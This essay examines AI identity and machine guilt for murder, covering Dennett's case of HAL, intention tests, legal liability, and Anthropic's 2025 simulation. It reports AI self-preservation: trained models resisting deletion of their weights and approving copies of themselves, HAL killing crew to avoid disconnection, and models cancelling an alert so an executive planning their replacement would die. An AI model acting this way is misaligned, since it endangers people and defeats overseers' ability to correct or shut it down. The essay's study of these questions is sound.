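If a team's agents are copies of one model, the number of members depends on what we count as a believer. The three agents are three believers who disagree if we count each thread, but one believer who gives inconsistent answers if we count only the model. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Artificial Self* that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. If they are right, we may have to choose a way of counting for each purpose, and the best one for predicting what a team will do might not be the best one for deciding which copy is guilty of something.

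### A mind without an ordinary self

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, suggests that a machine beyond human level might not have an ordinary self. He thinks people have a deep habit of dividing the world into an inner subject and everything outside it. Evolution gave us this habit because it favoured creatures that protected themselves, and the habit brought a fear of extinction with it. It also makes us feel that there must be a definite answer to whether we would survive having our minds uploaded to a computer.

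Shanahan adapts an example from the philosopher John Campbell to show how a mind could lack this habit. In it, intelligent creatures regularly split in two and regularly merge. When one splits, each half inherits all its memories, and when two merge, they pass on as much as possible of both mental lives. Between these events they stay separate for long enough to think something through. They could do science, and they could wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceived was an illusion. But they would more naturally conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, I am", as Descartes did. Digital minds could live like this more easily than animals, because computers can copy and combine memories. Shanahan thinks questions of personal survival would lose their significance for such a being, and that we would have no reason to expect it to want to reproduce or modify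 itself.

He presents this only as a possibility, and he allows that powerful and destructive machines might never reach this condition. His argument also relies on the machine not having our biological heritage. Language models lack that heritage, but they learn from the writing of people who fear death.

An experiment on current models suggests that self-preservation depends on what a system takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with their weights, others with the running process, and others with their goal, their preferences or their whole family of models. Although the dialogues expressed no wishes or values, the versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights.

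The same versions were much less attached to any one copy. They approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over their work, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. Versions that identified with the running process approved only 11% of the time even when the replacement was identical, since that process would end either way. The models made these choices in imagined scenarios, and Hao and Ho didn't test whether they would act on them.

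A machine that didn't identify with one body or process might therefore accept shutdown more easily, as Shanahan's account suggests. But it might care about whatever it did identify with. In the experiment, versions whose supposed selves could exist in many places approved making another copy of themselves between 42% and 53% of the time, even though the copy would serve no practical purpose. The original models approved 15% of the time.

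A machine could also resist shutdown without any attachment to a self. Bostrom's machine that cares only about counting sand can't count while it is switched off, so it has an instrumental reason to keep running. That reason disappears if another machine would count the sand equally well. But if people planned to switch off every machine that counted sand, the first machine would have a reason to stop them, even if it had no concept of its own death.

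## Murder, intention and guilt

Bostrom's sand-counting machine might kill the people who were about to switch it off. Witnesses could agree that it killed them but disagree about whether it murdered them, because calling a killing murder also attributes a state of mind to the killer and assigns blame.

In 1981 a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him to death. He had entered the arm's workspace without following the instructions for shutting it down. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from the 1990s republished online in 2020, Dennett recalls reading about the accident in a Philadelphia newspaper. He notes that machines kill workers somewhere every day, but that people imagine a robot might have evil intentions and so be capable of murder.

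The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between causal and capacity responsibility. In this case, the arm had causal responsibility because it brought about the death, but it lacked capacity responsibility, which is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about what to do in that light, and act accordingly.

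### What murder requires

Murder is an unlawful killing by someone with an especially culpable state of mind. Manslaughter is an unlawful killing that the law treats as less serious, and a pure accident isn't a crime. If a demolition worker brings down a building and a man inside dies, the category that applies depends largely on the worker's state of mind. Legal systems draw the lines in different places. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced the law of many American states, ranks states of mind from purpose down to negligence.

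| What the worker had in mind | State of mind | Usual offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to kill the man | Purpose | Murder |
| She wanted to finish on time, and was practically certain that he would die | Knowledge | Murder |
| She knew that someone might well be inside, and didn't check | Recklessness | Manslaughter, or murder in extreme cases |
| She never thought about it, though any careful worker would have | Negligence | Negligent homicide |
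| She checked properly, but he broke in a moment later | None of these | None |

The same building falls on the same man in every row, so we might not be able to tell from a film of the event whether it was murder.

Murder needs an act that causes death, a victim of the right kind (in law, a living human being), the required mental state (mens rea), and an agent whom others can properly hold responsible. The act has to be something the agent did. Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, imagines that Josephine smashes a priceless vase during an epileptic seizure. The seizure moved her body, so smashing the vase wasn't her act, and we wouldn't blame her for it.

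The mens rea also has to be connected to the death in the right way. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a standard example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but didn't intend to kill anyone by losing control of the car.

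A murder conviction doesn't always require an intention to kill. *The Guilty Mind* (Mann, 2009) describes an Illinois case in which police surprised three burglars leaving a warehouse, and an officer mistook a detective for one of them and shot him dead. There was no evidence that one of the burglars, Hickman, had ever been armed, but the courts found him guilty of murder because Illinois law counted certain deaths during a serious crime as murder. Mann's essay defends the older principle that nobody is guilty of murder without intending to kill. Under the Illinois rule, a machine could be guilty of murder without intending to kill, but it would still need whatever state of mind burglary requires.

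### When a death is intended

Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that researchers can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent that chose action *a* intended an outcome *o* if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause *o* as well. For a single outcome, we can write the test as

U(*a*) ≤ U(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed),

where U is how much the agent expects to get of what it values and *a*′ is the alternative action.

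Suppose a machine controls the pumps in a mine. A fire breaks out in a tunnel where a man is working, and the machine floods the tunnel, knowing that he will drown. Saving the mine is worth 10 to the machine and the man's life is worth 0, so flooding the tunnel gives it 10. If the man had been certain to die anyway, leaving the pumps off would have given it 0, because the mine would still have burned. The machine would still have done better by flooding the tunnel, so it didn't intend his death.

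Now suppose there is no fire, and the man is on his way to switch the machine off. Staying on is worth 10 to it, so it floods the tunnel. If he had been certain to die before he reached the switch, the machine would also have got 10 by leaving the pumps off, so it intended his death. Saying that it only wanted to keep him away from the switch wouldn't excuse it, because killing him was how it did that.

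This definition captures what lawyers call *direct* intent. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that the law also recognises *oblique* intent, a term from Jeremy Bentham, which covers side effects that were extremely likely. The machine that put out the fire could have oblique intent, and under the Model Penal Code its knowledge that the man would die could be enough for murder. But causing a death that was very likely isn't always wrongful. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, knowing that he will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

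Researchers can also test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether a system then acts differently. In one test, a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

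The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra remark probably made the request more suspicious. So before we infer an intention from a change in behaviour, we have to rule out other reasons for the change.

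### The case against HAL

In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. When HAL seems to have made a mistake, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Frank and the three hibernating crew members, and Dave then disconnects it.

Dennett argues that HAL wouldn't need emotions to be guilty of murder. Courts don't excuse cold-blooded killers for feeling nothing, and Mr Spock, the supposedly emotionless officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind (mens rea). Purposes and beliefs are enough for that, and Dennett thinks many existing programs have them. The traditional legal phrase "malice aforethought" doesn't require ill will either. Searle could accept this and still say that an unconscious machine has no real purposes.

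Deep Blue had purposes and beliefs in Dennett's sense, and he credits it with beating Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, it took a distant pawn because it had calculated that it had time. Its designers wouldn't have dared to play that move. They deserve congratulations, as Kasparov's teachers do, but nobody credits the teachers with winning his games.

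Deep Blue still couldn't be guilty of anything, because a program that can only play legal chess moves has no opportunity to do wrong. We might blame a human grandmaster for winning if he knew that losing on purpose would save a life, but Deep Blue couldn't know that. To face such a choice, it would need far more information about the world and a way of managing many projects at once.

It would also have to become what Dennett calls a *higher-order intentional system*, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He considers this necessary for moral responsibility, and a 1996 draft of the essay refers to a paper where he made the same claim twenty years earlier. Deep Blue's designers programmed it not to search the same line of play twice, but it couldn't notice a bad habit in its own play, criticise it and change it. This ability matters because when we blame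 someone for acting on a cruel desire, we expect him to be able to recognise the desire and reject it.

HAL seems to have the required higher-order states. It says it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, so it notices that the fault is new to it. It also complains that it can't put a suspicion about the mission out of its mind. Unlike Deep Blue, language models can easily write such sentences. But the sentences are good evidence of higher-order states only if what a model writes about its goals reflects those goals and can change them.

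Dennett adds that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, though not much, since many people we hold responsible are bad at imagining how others feel. He thought a machine would in practice need years of experience in a body to acquire this understanding, but that engineers could then copy the result. Language models have acquired much information about human life from text alone, so the years in a body seem less necessary than he expected.

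He then considers three excuses for HAL.

HAL says it is afraid. If its designers gave it states that work like emotions, those states could break down as human emotions do, after a sudden shock or under the stress of the mission. Dennett thinks such insanity should reduce HAL's responsibility, as it would a person's.

HAL's makers trained it for its mission, and training can amount to brainwashing if it damages an agent's ability to think for itself. Dennett's test is whether new evidence and arguments can still change the agent's mind. People who pass this test can be responsible for acting on values that others taught them, and so could a trained machine. Bostrom's machine would have a better excuse if no argument could make it care about anything except sand.

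HAL may have killed under duress. It learned that the astronauts might disconnect it, and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel it expects disconnection to bring an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness". Dennett suggests that this threat might be enough to justify killing in self-defence. HAL might also have believed that the mission would fail without it and that the mission mattered more than any life on board.

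The plea of duress is the weakest of the three. It might apply to the two astronauts who discussed disconnecting HAL, but the three hibernating crew members posed no threat. Many legal systems don't allow people to kill the innocent to save themselves, however frightened they are. HAL's belief that the mission mattered most is also a weak excuse, since many human murderers have believed their cause mattered more than their victims.

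### Whether HAL was a victim

Dennett also thinks that disconnecting HAL was a serious moral matter but not murder. Dave removed HAL's memory units without destroying them, so somebody could have put them back. Dennett calls this assault because it left HAL "indefinitely comatose against his will". He adds that if HAL didn't know the process was reversible, its trainers may be partly to blame for what HAL did.

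In law, Dave couldn't have murdered or assaulted HAL, because HAL isn't a human being. Dennett's claim is moral, and it depends on HAL having a will that others can wrong. Clarke's novel describes HAL as conscious, which makes the claim easier to accept. If HAL had only Schwitzgebel's desires*, which involve no experience, it would be much less clear that disconnecting it wronged anyone.

Dennett's reasoning suggests that smashing HAL's memory units would have been worse than assault, and might have been murder, if HAL was enough like a person. But the usual reasons for thinking murder so terrible don't fully apply to machines. A human death is permanent and ends the only life the victim has, whereas a machine might have a backup or many copies. Even if HAL had a claim not to be disconnected, it had already killed four men and was a danger to Dave, who could plead self-defence far more convincingly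 than HAL could.

Being able to commit murder and being a possible victim of it are also separate matters. A newborn baby can be murdered but can't murder anyone. A machine might be able to commit murder without being a possible victim of it, if it understood and broke our moral rules but had no welfare for us to harm.

### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and J. W. Sanders thought Dennett's conditions were unnecessary for moral agency. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they argued that a system can be a moral agent without free will or mental states if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, can change the rules by which it does so, and can cause moral good or evil. They distinguished *accountability* from *responsibility*, arguing that we can identify a program as the source of some evil, and modify, isolate or delete it, without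 thinking it deserves blame.

The distinction is useful because we often need to stop a dangerous machine before anybody can say whether it has a mind. But murder requires mens rea, so if we leave mental states out of the account, we can conclude only that the machine was the source of a wrongful death, not that it committed murder.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a higher standard. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

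- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it wouldn't have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have.

These conditions distinguish a poisoner who planned the crime from a sleepwalker who hurts someone. Many people think that no computer could have alternative possibilities, because its circuits determine what it does next. List replies that the same objection might apply to human brains. He argues that whether an agent has options depends on how we describe it. A description of every circuit may allow only one next step, while a description of the agent's beliefs and goals leaves several actions open. He considers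 those options real if we can explain the agent's behaviour well only in terms of its beliefs and goals.

List denies that a chess computer has free will, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that gives a move for each position, without mentioning choices. This is convincing for a simple program but less so for AlphaZero, because nobody could use such a rule to explain its games. List allows that a system may have free will when explanations that don't treat it as an agent become infeasible in practice.

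He doesn't think that free will requires consciousness, or that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes may have free will, but a responsible agent must also be able to think in moral terms. On his view, then, a machine could freely kill someone and still not be guilty of murder. Puttergill raises a similar problem for Dennett, arguing that the intentional stance can explain what a system does without showing that it deserves blame.

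On another view, blame makes sense only between beings who share a moral life. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible involves feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. He thought we suspend these feelings towards someone we see only as a problem to manage or treat. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, quoted in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), suggest that full moral agents may have to be capable of guilt and indignation. If a machine killed someone and its developers simply retrained it, they would be treating it as a problem to manage.

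This view's strength is that it explains what blame is for. If I blame you for hurting me, I want you to understand what you did, answer for it and perhaps apologise. An apology a developer had programmed word for word would be worthless. But courts convict people who feel no remorse, and we still blame a cruel man who is indifferent to our resentment. Perhaps we can blame any agent that can understand a complaint and change its conduct because the complaint is justified. A machine without feelings might be able to do that.

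### Whether superhuman ability increases guilt

An agent has fewer excuses for causing harm that it foresaw. If the demolition worker had known for certain that the man was inside, she would have been guilty of murder, rather than just negligent. A superhuman machine would often know what a person could only have suspected. It would also have more ways of avoiding harm, which weakens a plea of duress. HAL might have had no good way to stop the astronauts from disconnecting it, but a far more capable machine could probably have found one that didn't kill anybody.

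Perfect foresight would also cause trouble for the law. Engineers who plan a motorway may know from past figures that about ten people a year will die on it. Nobody calls them murderers, partly because the road is worth having and partly because they don't know who will die. A superhuman planner might know that one of the ten will be a particular cyclist, and on which morning. If it built the road anyway, it would have done what the engineers did, but with the knowledge the Code requires for murder. I might excuse the planner for building the road but still blame it for failing to warn the cyclist, since a warning would have taken almost no effort.

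People sometimes say that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants, and would kill us with as little guilt. A builder who clears an anthill isn't a murderer, even though he may well know that he is killing thousands of ants. But the comparison combines several differences, most of which have nothing to do with the builder's intelligence.

The main reason clearing an anthill isn't murder is that ants are the wrong kind of victim. If a much cleverer being killed a woman, she would lose the same life, plans and relationships as if her neighbour had killed her. Her claim not to be killed depends on what she is like, which doesn't change when something cleverer arrives. We also hold an adult who harms a two-year-old more responsible because he is far more capable than the child.

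The builder and the ants also can't discuss where he builds. But we could ask a superhuman machine to stop, and one that had learned from human writing would know what murder is and why people object to it. If it understood our reasons and ignored them, it would be more like a human killer than the builder.

The comparison would be closer if the machine couldn't recognise people at all. Nozick's Martians, who see only particles, could predict every movement of a dying man without realising that anyone was dying. A machine like that might foresee events far better than any murderer and still lack mens rea. Superhuman ability therefore seems to increase a machine's guilt only if the machine understands what is at stake for the victim.

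### Whether people blame machines

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute guilty minds to machines. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that "can take his own decisions", and he either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season followed and many people fell seriously ill, or rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

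Participants rated the wrongness of the action, Jarvis's blame and his state of mind on scales from 1 to 7. Jarvis's knowledge affected these ratings much more than what kind of thing he was. The researchers measured each effect by partial eta squared, which is 0 when a factor explains none of the variation in people's answers.

| Effect on ratings of | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether Jarvis was a human, company or robot |
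|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.189 | 0.001 |
| Blame | 0.219 | 0.038 |

Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. They might have been speaking loosely, so Stuart and Kneer also offered them more cautious wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". They didn't favour these wordings any more for the robot than for the human.

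When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though this difference was barely statistically significant for the robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that a real injury makes people look for a human who is responsible.

The study is good evidence that people will readily use the language of guilty minds about robots, but it doesn't show that they are right. The story stated that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may have just accepted what they had read. It also called the robot "he", which may have encouraged them to imagine something like HAL. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average participant didn't agree that he *wanted* it. The study was about pollution, so we don't know whether people would call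 a robot a murderer.

### Whom the law holds responsible

Some lawyers have proposed punishing machines. In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy argued that an AI system could be criminally liable if it met both the physical and mental requirements of an offence, and he compared deleting its software to a death sentence. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" with a legal status of their own.

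It is unclear what punishing a machine would achieve. Deleting a dangerous program protects people, but so does scrapping a faulty lift, which isn't punishment. Stuart and Kneer doubt that publicly unplugging one robot would warn the others. The threat of being unplugged might deter a superhuman machine that understood it and cared about staying on, but a machine that capable might also be good at avoiding detection. Punishing a machine could even help the people behind it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, once we have blamed the computer, we may see no need to investigate anyone else.

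Courts convict companies of crimes even though companies don't have minds of their own in the ordinary sense. But a company acts through people. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that for two thousand years, the law has controlled nonhuman legal persons through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. This applies to Hindu idols and rivers as well as corporations. An AI agent may act without any such person behind it, even if it is called a legal person, so companies may not be a precedent for convicting one.

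Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold people responsible for what AI programs do. They think that current programs don't have intentions as humans do, which could let users escape laws that require intent. They therefore propose that courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would judge the people and companies that design and use the program by objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they replaced an employee with a program.

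Ayres and Balkin point out that the law often looks at what a person really intended in order to protect human freedom. For example, people might be afraid to criticise politicians if any honest mistake could make them liable. Programs have no such freedom to protect. This is a good argument for making companies pay for harm, but it doesn't extend easily to murder, because a presumed intention would be a poor reason to call anyone a murderer. Ayres and Balkin's own examples are defamation and copyright.

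Gervais and Nay (2026) go further in *The Phantom Agent* and argue that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they enforce a contract that someone claims to have signed as a joke if his words and behaviour seemed serious. So a court could treat a machine's actions as intentional for a particular purpose and assign responsibility to people, without deciding whether the machine has a mind. This approach is sensible for contracts, but judges and juries in a murder trial infer intent from conduct because they can't observe it directly, and they are still trying to discover what the defendant had in mind.

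O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but needn't have any rights, and requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

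Many crimes require a state of mind, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ways for courts to attribute one to AI agents. A court might say that an agent "knew" whatever information was in its input, or treat its written reasoning as evidence of what it meant to do. They think many of the mental states the law refers to are functional, so an intention may largely be a disposition to do what furthers some end. They add that courts could adopt these rules even if the agents had no real mental states, because the rules are meant to protect people.

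In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a much worse precedent for duties without rights in the laws that once governed enslaved people. They reject those laws as a model and leave open whether AI systems might one day have interests that the law should protect.

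In practice, people sue the makers or suppliers of an AI system over a death linked to it. Gervais and Nay's main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought against a chatbot company after her teenage son took his own life. The chatbot wasn't a defendant, and the claim was for wrongful death, not murder. Gervais and Nay find that courts are starting to treat such systems as products and to ask whether the design was defective and the harm foreseeable. A court can answer these questions about the company's conduct without deciding whether the chatbot believed or wanted anything.

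### A simulated killing

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which language models from several companies worked as email agents at fictional firms. In the most extreme one, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room where he would soon die. The model could cancel the alert that would have brought help, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. The danger was simulated, and Anthropic stressed how contrived the situation was. Hernandez Delgado cites research of this kind in her critique of *Law-Following AI*.

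The lack of an executive doesn't necessarily rule out attempted murder. In many legal systems, a man who shoots at an empty bed, believing that his enemy is asleep in it, is guilty of that crime. Ashton likewise thinks that a definition of intent shouldn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. The answer depends on what the model believed and intended, if it believed and intended anything.

To be guilty of attempted murder, the model must have believed that a real man would die. If it took the emails for a test or a story, cancelling the alert was more like firing a stage pistol. Smith and colleagues' work on deception shows how hard it is to tell which a model believed, since models sometimes treat an invented situation as fiction and sometimes seem to accept it as real. A model that thought the man was probably fictional might have been reckless, but recklessness isn't usually enough for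 that charge.

The model must also have cancelled the alert so that the executive would die or at least, in some legal systems, believing that he would. Based on Ward and colleagues' test, researchers could tell the model that the executive will die whether or not the alert goes out. If it then had no preference for cancelling, that would be evidence that it had been aiming at his death. If it still preferred to cancel, it might have had some other reason, such as a belief that it should stop false alarms. In another version, the executive would have no plan to replace the model. If the model then cancelled the alert much less often, his death was probably a means of avoiding replacement.

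Finally, there would have to be an agent we could properly blame. That agent, whether the model, the conversation or a character, would have to be the same thing that had the belief and the intention. The agent would also need beliefs about its own goals, an understanding of why killing is wrong, and the ability to act on that understanding. If its instructions or training had left it unable to respond to reasons, it might have the excuse of brainwashing that Dennett describes.

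Anthropic's experiment doesn't establish all of these things, so at most we can say the models acted as if they were attempting murder. Developers still have good reason to worry about the result, because if a model cancelled a real alert, the man in the room would die whether or not it counted as murder.
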